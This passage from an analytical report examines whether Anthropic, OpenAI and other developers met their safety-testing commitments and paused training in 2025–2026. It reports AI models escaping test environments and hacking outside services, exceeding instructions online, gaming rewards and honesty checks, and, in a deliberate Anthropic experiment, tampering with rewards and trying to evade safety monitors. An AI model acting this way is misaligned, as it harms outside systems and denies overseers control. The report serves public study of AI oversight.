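Anthropic's updates page lists two revisions of the policy in 2025 and no missed test. The next relevant entries are from February 2026. Anthropic had promised a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. The system card for the first such model, Opus 4.6, was public by 6 February, but the sabotage report, which gave the fuller argument, came out at least four days later, on 10 February. This did not breach the promise, which had no deadline.

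On the same day, Anthropic acknowledged that although it had concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgement than it would like. In an external review of the company's February Risk Report, METR found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. METR also criticised the August report.

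An allegation about timing followed in April. Version 3.0 of the policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of a model's risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. The 30-day rule for internal models that pose significantly greater risks was also in force. Staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, 42 days later. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company probably broke the first rule and may have broken the second.

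The accusation under the first rule depends on what "publicly deploy" means. Anthropic's launch partners had been using the model for some weeks before 7 April, when the company announced access for about 40 more organisations. Anthropic cited the public-deployment rule in its system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion. The post's author argues that if access for the 40 organisations was a public deployment, access for the partners must have been one too. A commenter replied that the phrase most naturally means making a model available to ordinary people, and that the passage in the card may have been left over from an earlier plan for a general release. Under the commenter's definition, neither group's access triggered the rule.

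The second charge is weaker. Anthropic described the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it isn't clear whether an increase of that size counts as significant. Even if it does, the 30 days began only when the company made its determination. Publication on 7 April would have been in time if Anthropic made the determination on or after 9 March, about two weeks into internal use. The post's author doubts that the dates matter much for catastrophic risk, but sees them as a test of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. In May, Anthropic revised its approach to such updates on individual models in version 3.3 of the policy. It did not mention the dispute in its brief announcement of the change.

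Anthropic also made a small correction to the 7 April document. In the changelog to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it clarified on 10 April that testers had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system, so the test was less complete than the first version had implied.

Anthropic made a more serious admission in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, between May 2025 and April 2026 the company's filters against biological weapons did not cover the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. This was a failure of safeguards, but it also revealed a gap in Anthropic's assessments, because the February Risk Report, written during that period, had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic retrospectively raised its February risk rating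 from very low to low.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the human side of the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and a sample of the others and found no clear misuse. The company still concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it did not know about.

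For the same report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to look for omissions in the draft. The resulting review stated that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into that data. Anthropic called the criticism fair. It also disclosed in the report that an internal model, Model 2, had not gone through the company's full set of pre-release tests.

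Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, and its policy no longer sets a testing schedule that the company could have missed. But Mowshowitz points out that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had therefore tested the model that scored highest less completely than the weaker ones it had prepared for outside use. To address the risk that an internal model speeds up dangerous research, it should have tested the strongest model most completely.

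Anthropic has met some deadlines early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its filters against biological weapons, almost three months before the target date. To meet the goal, the system had to match or exceed the combined findings of outside participants paid for each weakness they found, a comparison Anthropic made itself.

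### Reported and alleged lapses at other developers

The most detailed account of rushed testing elsewhere concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test the company's latest models, down from several months. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week.

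The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier checkpoints rather than the version it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models, and that automation and other efficiencies had shortened testing. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Even if the critics were right, OpenAI had probably not missed a deadline. Its doubling rule set no minimum length for a round of tests, so a hurried round could still be on time. OpenAI dropped the rule within a week of the article.

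Critics have faulted Google and xAI for publishing safety information late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, a short report that covered its safety tests, on 16 April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this and said the model had undergone rigorous safety checks. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a report on dangerous abilities. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, then said it had tested for them, and the model card came out six weeks after the release.

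In both cases the delay in publication is documented, but it doesn't show that the tests were late. Outsiders can't tell from the delay whether a developer finished its tests before release and took weeks to publish the results, or released the model and tested it while writing the report.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers on whether they had measured how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It lists a trial for Anthropic and "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with a version of Claude that had no safeguards and some with only basic internet resources. The missing trials are a gap in the evidence, but a developer is in breach only if it had promised to run one.

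### Why silence is weak evidence of good conduct

Anthropic has admitted far more lapses than any other developer, but this is weak evidence about who tests best, because a developer can miss a deadline only if it has set one. Suppose one company promises a test every 91 days and finishes on day 94, while another promises to test "regularly" and finishes on day 200. Only the first has broken its promise, although the second company's model went untested for more than twice as long. Anthropic's own delay would have been allowed under the six-month limit that replaced the old one.

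The record also depends on which companies review their own compliance. Anthropic found its 2024 shortfalls through such a review, and a company that doesn't run one has no findings to disclose. A company that does check can still miss problems for a long time. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discovered Claude had hacked real websites during its cybersecurity tests only after events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

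Developers that publish more can also reveal more of their mistakes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. These were not missed tests, but Anthropic presents the document as part of an effort to report on its models' behaviour more often. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to the August report about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in that report and was surprised mainly that Anthropic chose to reveal so many. If he is right about how common such mistakes are, other developers have probably made some that nobody outside has heard about.

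## Has OpenAI ever paused training because of a check?

OpenAI has paused training because of a check once, and only in part. In August 2026 it paused some of its work on Astra, which was still in training, after tests suggested that the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company also stopped training more broadly twice that year, but both times in response to an incident in which a model had gone beyond its limits. Separately, it held back its largest RL run for more than two weeks while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards.

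The table classifies these and related steps by the kinds of pause defined earlier.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it | Kind of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 July | Postponed the GPT-5.6 models | US government concerns about cyber risks | Delaying a release |
| By 20 July | Paused access to an internal model built for long tasks | Failures during internal use | None of the defined kinds, because it stopped use and not training |
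| July | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | Stopping after an incident |
| July or August | Paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy | The Hugging Face incident | Stopping after an incident |
| From 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Capability tests | Stopping because of a test result, for part of the work |
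| August | Put off Astra's release | Capability tests | Delaying a release |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest RL run | The incident and the early Astra results | Postponing a run, partly in order to test |
| Late September to 1 October | Halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models | An incident on 20 September | Stopping after an incident |
| Late September | Gave up training the model involved and planned a fresh run | The same incident | Closest to rolling back, but it goes further |

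### The two-week pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working in any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored code execution in a more limited and secure form. Models learn to program by running code, so the restriction probably interrupted some RL training even before OpenAI paused RL.

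The two-week pause applied to RL on the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, stage attacks on them and extend its monitoring. Until then it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored some training runs in which models used tools. OpenAI later confirmed that the pause had included some of Astra's training.

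OpenAI has not published the pause's start and end dates. ABC News reported on 18 August that OpenAI "would pause" some training, but OpenAI's announcement that day described the two-week pause in the past tense. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the company's first halt to July.

The timing helps to show what caused the pause. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. Earlier that week, at the Black Hat security conference, its staff had described a slowdown in testing. One of them, Michael Dalton, said OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. The slowdown therefore started before OpenAI reached that conclusion, although staff may have seen early results by then.

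OpenAI has given more than one explanation for slowing down. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted by thezvi). But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training infrastructure. The company may well have had several reasons to improve its safeguards, but it linked the two-week pause to the incident in its fullest account of that pause.

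### The Astra result

On 7 August, OpenAI announced its preliminary finding that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, the higher of its two levels. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in programming and cybersecurity. OpenAI based its finding on these tests and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

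OpenAI then paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluations met the requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, so the pause probably delayed work on making Astra more capable for longer than it delayed testing.

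OpenAI did not say which "workloads" it paused, and the word could mean training runs, tests or other uses of the model. But if only some of Astra's training met the requirements on 18 August, the rest had presumably stopped, which fits the definition of stopping because of a test result. This is the clearest case of an interim check interrupting development at OpenAI, although the company has not named a run that the result stopped.

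The incident complicates this reading because OpenAI was already tightening security for all its frontier research, so some Astra workloads might have paused in August whatever the tests had shown. OpenAI does attribute the strictness of the rules for Astra to the model's test result. It required its highest level of security because the model might be Critical.

OpenAI acted on a preliminary finding and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after announcing that finding. In the fuller assessment, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and used two previously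 unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it found unknown weaknesses in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks on both.

If OpenAI had acted only on the confirmed rating, it could have trained Astra for another 25 days under weaker controls, almost as long as the month Anthropic once allowed for a full assessment. OpenAI's response on 7 August shows why testers need to be able to raise an alarm during an interim check before they are sure.

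### Was this a first?

Axios wrote on 7 August that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models because of cyber concerns. Forlini claimed more broadly that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns.

The broader claim, that OpenAI has paused development because of a check, is doubtful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access to the model. It then used what it had learned to design new evaluations and improve the model's alignment. This counts as a pause in development only if development includes internal use. Either way, OpenAI acted because of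 how the model behaved in use, not because of a test result.

An earlier delay doesn't contradict the narrower claim either. OpenAI postponed the launch of GPT-5.6 for some weeks because the US government had raised cybersecurity concerns, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). There is no sign that the delay interrupted training. Anthropic's rollback of Claude Mythos Preview in February doesn't contradict the claim, since it was a response to reward hacking.

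The claim therefore holds in a limited form. There is no publicly known earlier case of OpenAI stopping work on an unfinished model because of a capability test of that model. A developer could have done this before without announcing it, and OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to announce this decision because it had disclosed the Hugging Face incident only weeks earlier.

### The run that OpenAI held back

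On 18 August OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, a summary from the same week, treats this hold as separate from the two-week pause. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. In September the company said it had held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra "for longer".

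Before going ahead, OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to try to learn how its models behaved, whether the new safeguards worked, and whether there was enough evidence that training was producing well-aligned models. This is a sensible way to test a training setup. If a model in a small run starts to cheat its scoring rule or probe the boundaries of its environment, the developer can fix the problem before a more capable model could learn the same habit.

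But a small run is not enough to fully answer the question. The larger run uses more compute so that the model learns things it would not learn in a smaller one, and these may include new ways to cheat.

This was the closest OpenAI came in 2026 to stopping training to run a test. It was not a strict case, because OpenAI's evidence came at least partly from other, smaller runs. OpenAI's descriptions also differ, so it is unclear whether the large run had already begun.

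OpenAI restarted the run once its new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not publish the results of the smaller runs or say what result would have kept the large run paused. On 1 September, it described two tests of Astra's behaviour, which are the nearest thing to published evidence.

In one test, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, tried to attack those systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. The other test began just after an automatic reviewer had blocked one of the model's actions. The model could stop or look for a safer alternative, but it failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weak setting to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

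These are good results, and the contrast with Sol suggests that Astra's training had improved. They are weaker evidence about the held run because it was for a later version of Astra. Astra may also have recognised some of the tests, as it often did in Apollo Research's samples.

### What OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a standard for safeguards, but it paused only part of the work on Astra. Whether the partial pause complied with the framework depends on when OpenAI specified the standard, and the company has not given a date.

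On the reading most favourable to OpenAI, it met this condition almost at once. It reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced a set of controls the next day. Work that met those controls could continue, provided that they reduced the risk enough. On a stricter reading, a list of controls isn't yet a standard. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that over the preceding weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, which suggests that they were still taking shape. On this reading, all of Astra's development should have stopped for at least part of August.

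Other passages in the framework help explain why OpenAI chose a partial pause. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards, should aim for steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A complete halt would have been hard to justify under that instruction if some of Astra's training was already secure. The extra protection during development also applies to models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, so the company was right to act before it had confirmed the rating.

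The framework also provides for interim checks directly, but sets no schedule for them. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company must choose "an appropriate checkpoint during development" and assess it under the framework. OpenAI did not say whether it tested Astra under this clause or in preparation for release. This matters because the clause would let the company choose when to test, and nothing it has published shows how long Astra had been near the Critical level by the August tests.

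OpenAI's larger, earlier failure was not specifying how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. A post from that time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet specified these responses. They were still missing in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was only then rewriting the document.

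OpenAI therefore had to decide what safeguards a Critical model required while it was developing one. It could reasonably have concluded that some controls couldn't be specified years in advance. But a promise to halt "until we have specified safeguards" is strict only if the developer must meet a standard that it didn't write at the time. OpenAI's partial pause may have been a sound safety decision, but outsiders can't tell whether it complied with the promise.

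### The September halt

On 20 September, an internal research model briefly gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company linked the pause to this incident. Hours before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites that summer, and Condon's account connects the pause to those disclosures. In both accounts, OpenAI paused training because of what its models had done, not because of a capability test.

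The halt was broader than the summer pause, when smaller training runs and evaluations had continued in August. It covered training, evaluations and any use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. Stopping evaluations is a problem for interim checks, because testers can't measure what a model can do with tools if they can't safely run it with them. The developer has to secure its test environments before it can learn anything more about the danger.

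OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that its fixes worked and completing further adversarial testing, in which people try to defeat the safeguards. It planned to start a new run with additional alignment improvements rather than continue training the same model. This went further than rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, presumably because the company wanted to change how the model learned from the start.

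Training resumed on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October and had barred internet access during frontier training. The halt lasted six days if it began when OpenAI announced it, and at most 11, since the incident took place on 20 September.

Stopping for one or two weeks gave OpenAI time to fix known problems but not to rule out others. The September incident came 23 days after the company restarted its large run under the new requirements. In October, the day before OpenAI announced that training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had also begun searching for weaknesses in its research infrastructure itself. These findings show that OpenAI resumed before anyone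 had found all the weaknesses, though waiting until it was certain that none remained could have meant stopping indefinitely.

The White House put little pressure on OpenAI to stop for longer. Asked about AI development around that time, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

### The cost of pausing

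OpenAI has not said what either halt cost. The only published dollar estimate is for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face hack, which experts told Fortune probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That equals roughly one to three days of idle processors at the illustrative price of $4.8 million a day used earlier for a stopped cluster. The estimate excludes staff time, new security systems and delayed models.

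Altman told Heath that during the pause OpenAI had shifted a lot of compute to alignment research and its new monitoring systems.

The delay to products is hard to measure too. On 18 August Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later releases (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). In September OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had published no earlier release date, so the length of that delay is unknown. Astra was available by 11 September, at most five weeks after OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical rating.

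By then OpenAI was short of computing power for its customers. It had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Processors freed by a training halt could therefore serve paying customers. OpenAI has not estimated how much the halts delayed later models.

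### Praise and doubts

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports her argument that pacing does not require a fixed delay and that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. The hold on OpenAI's largest run fits this description better than the two-week pause does, because the company tied the end of the hold to new requirements rather than a date.

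Andrew Freedman, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also thought more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. But he warned that market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment would determine how long such efforts lasted. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, so the company had reasons to slow down apart from any particular test.

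Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many in the industry believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions, and said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. The September incident supports both critics, because OpenAI again stopped after a model had got past its controls, even though it had spent the summer strengthening them.

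Others doubted that the company's slowdown would be enough. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, said that researchers at the developers were worried because the problem was apparently "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought. Pausing RL can stop such behaviour from getting worse while engineers work on it, but it does not remove what a model has already learned.

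刘 describes more cynical reactions from the public. Some people asked what evidence they would see that OpenAI had completed its security work. Others suspected marketing, or wondered whether developers would start citing safety when a training run was simply going badly, which an outsider would find hard to detect.

OpenAI's finances make its motives harder to judge. Its revenue rose 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. A company under that pressure has more to lose by slowing down, which is a reason to take the pause seriously, but it also has more reason to present an unrelated delay as caution.

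The Astra result is harder to dismiss as marketing, because OpenAI published detailed evidence for its rating and accepted tighter limits on its product. OpenAI's account of the two-week pause relies more on the company's word. OpenAI could strengthen that account by publishing when the pause began, which runs stopped and what its testers found during it.

Altman has said that the whole field will need shared safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". At a company meeting in September, he also discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. Neither statement commits OpenAI to stopping training if a test produces a particular result.

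## Has Anthropic, or any other developer, paused training because of a check?

Anthropic has paused training because of a check in one clear case. In February 2026 it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning undesirable behaviour during reinforcement learning and discarded three days of training. The check concerned the model's behaviour, not its dangerous abilities. Anthropic also interrupted some training that summer, after its models had broken into real computer systems, and in November it postponed its next pre-training run. OpenAI is the only developer that has publicly reported stopping a run because of a capability test.

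Most of what outsiders know comes from an account Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the break-ins. It covers the rollback, a freeze on changes to RL environments, a large reassignment of staff and a pause in some RL. The first three began months before the July incidents, so they were not a response to them, although the account presents all four together.

### Three days of discarded training

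The rollback started because Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traced the habit to training environments whose prompts did mention one. Addressing the reviewer had presumably helped the model's score there, and habits learned in RL can carry over to other tasks.

The model was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. It was adding excessive disclaimers and caveats, which can make an answer look candid without making it more accurate.

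Anthropic then went back to a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the behaviour, changed the environments so that they would not teach it again, and resumed RL from there. Repairing the environments alone would have left the model with the habit it had already learned. Further training might have weakened the habit, or might only have made it harder to see. Going back to the checkpoint also meant losing whatever useful skills the model had gained in those three days.

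This is the clearest public example of a developer discarding completed training because of a check during the run. It shows that Anthropic will give up training time over bad model behaviour, but it is only indirect evidence of how the company would respond to a test score that indicated dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic has not published the cost. At the illustrative $4.8 million a day for a whole cluster, three days would cost $14.4 million, but the RL run may have used only part of a cluster. Staff also had to find the cause and repair the environments.

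The loss was small because Anthropic caught the problem early. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, also tended to hack its rewards, and Anthropic did not detect this until late in training. If a developer discovers on day 40 a habit that the model learned on day 5, it has to give up 35 days of training or try to remove the habit some other way. Frequent checks keep the lost training small enough that a developer is willing to roll back.

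### The April freeze

After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic expanded its monitoring from a few classifiers (small models that sort material into acceptable and suspicious) to an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to make the final decision on each one the system flagged. Reward hacks and misconfigurations were turning up faster than staff could filter or fix them.

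Staff also discovered that a fraction of runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning. Developers read this reasoning to learn why a model acted as it did. If training rewards the model for how the reasoning looks, the model may learn to write what scores well and leave out its real reasons. Anthropic traced the mistake to several misconfigurations in its production code and found other problems that had accumulated there.

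In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and overhauled the code behind them. Rewards and environments had to meet an agreed specification. The teams that had built the environments spent the month testing and fixing them, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used in another training run.

The freeze applied to changes, so runs could in principle continue with the environments they already had. It still interrupted part of the training, because Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks, misconfiguration or similar problems, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Models had presumably already trained on some of them. The 10% figure does not measure how much training was affected, because a run may use some environments far more often than others.

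Checking the training material, as was done here, can catch a fault before any model learns from it. But a reviewer could easily approve an environment whose prompt happens to mention a reviewer. A developer also needs to check the model's behaviour, which in February revealed what such prompts were teaching it.

During the month, Anthropic gave up new environments, a main source of improvement in RL, and a lot of staff time. It has not quantified either loss.

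### Flags that reviewers wrongly dismissed

Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags from the automated monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The monitors missed other flawed environments.

Even a few wrong dismissals can nearly double the number of flawed environments that stay in training. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, 100 of them flawed, and its monitors flag 90 of the flawed ones and, by mistake, 60 sound ones. Reviewers then have 150 flags to examine, and two in five are false alarms. If they uphold 90% of the correct flags but dismiss the other nine, 19 flawed environments stay in training instead of 10.

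Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects its reviewers to work more closely with the people who build the environments. The stricter criteria will also keep more good environments out of training while someone examines them. More precise monitors would avoid these delays by raising fewer false alarms. The same problem would affect a capability assessment in which automated tests raise an alarm and a busy expert decides whether it is real.

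To study the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic deliberately trained a model of the same class as its large Opus models on 80 real RL environments. Models had hacked these environments in actual runs, or reviewers had found them hackable. Anthropic then tested the trained model in simulated scenarios, some based on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It would also tamper with its own reward, give advice on building biological weapons if that satisfied a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

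Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved as much, which is good evidence that the hackable environments caused the difference. However, the model's exposure to hackable environments was much greater than in ordinary training, and another language model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its real environments contributed to the July incidents, but it treats this as a hypothesis and does not think cheating in training was the only cause.

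### The 150 engineers

Anthropic says it reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of the security effort that began in early April, and Nolan also dates the reassignment to that month. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) gives no date and reports the reassignment alongside the measures that followed the July incidents, which makes it easy to misdate. Most teams had finished before Anthropic disclosed any of the incidents.

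The effort slowed development without formally stopping a run. Some researchers moved from pre-training or RL to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic gave three reasons: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company was using autonomous agents on a scale that its older controls weren't built for, and its infrastructure was growing quickly. The first reason is about a model's capabilities, but Anthropic does not tie the decision to a particular test result.

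The engineers' work included blocking outbound traffic from the computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. It mostly didn't cover the company's evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where the July incidents happened.

### The pause after the July incidents

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened in tests where an outside organisation had mistakenly left the environment open to the internet, although the instructions said Claude had no internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the institute deliberately gave it internet access for a test.

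Anthropic stopped three things:

- outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, which resumed once the testers had agreed to a set of precautions;
- its own cybersecurity tests of those models, which it paused only briefly;
- higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, which it paused for several weeks.

Some coverage made the pause sound broader. Nolan wrote that Anthropic had paused "training of unreleased models", which could include pre-training and ordinary RL. Anthropic mentions pausing only the higher-risk environments, though its statement that "the majority of RL has resumed" could mean that more had stopped. The narrower reading, that pre-training and lower-risk RL continued throughout, is more likely. By 31 August, some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or a better monitor.

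Anthropic used the time to build a classifier meant to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment. In evaluations, it blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Using such a monitor in RL is harder because training can teach the model to avoid detection if undetected attempts earn a reward and blocked ones earn nothing. Anthropic modified the RL version to avoid creating this incentive but did not explain how.

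It also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

The incidents occurred during tests of the models' capabilities, so in a loose sense a check led to the pause. But Anthropic paused because the models had gone beyond the limits set for them, not because of their scores. OpenAI's two-week pause also followed an incident.

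It also marked a change of position. Mills and Sabin recall that Anthropic had argued there was no immediate need to pause over advancing capabilities as long as its safety guardrails were followed. The company could reply that the guardrails failed in July because its tests relied largely on a single layer of defence. It told Axios that the pauses in some training environments gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. That explains why the pause helped, but an earlier review of the test environments could have found the missing layers.

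### The postponed pre-training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full explanation. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

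Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. The company had disclosed several incidents earlier that year, and these may well have influenced what it now considered an adequate standard, but that is different from stopping because something has just gone wrong.

Anthropic based the delay on a comparison of its own defences with what it expected the new model to need. It could not test the model's capabilities because the model did not yet exist. Waiting is least disruptive before training starts, because the developer has no half-trained weights to protect and no finished work to throw away. However, the developer must then rely on a forecast of the model's abilities.

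Outsiders will also find it hard to judge when the wait should end. Amodei said Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic therefore decides what progress is enough. A published list of required controls would let readers see in January whether the company had met its standard or ended the delay without meeting it.

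Anthropic postponed a training run that had not begun, but several reports were unclear about what was delayed. Nolan (2026) is headlined *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, while StanislavKrym's title describes paused pre-training. The model's release will probably be delayed too, but Anthropic could recover some of the time in post-training.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. The company had also reassigned dozens of people to safety and security from work on making its models more capable, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior people in capability work.

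Constantin notes that the announcement came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company's policy contains two promises to delay development past that threshold, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing. Amodei instead presents Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary and unilateral. The postponement therefore shows that the company can decide to wait, but not whether those promises bind it.

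### How much does a six-week delay matter?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the illustrative price of $4.8 million a day, leaving a cluster idle for 42 days would cost about $202 million. Anthropic almost certainly did not leave one idle, since it could use the processors for other work.

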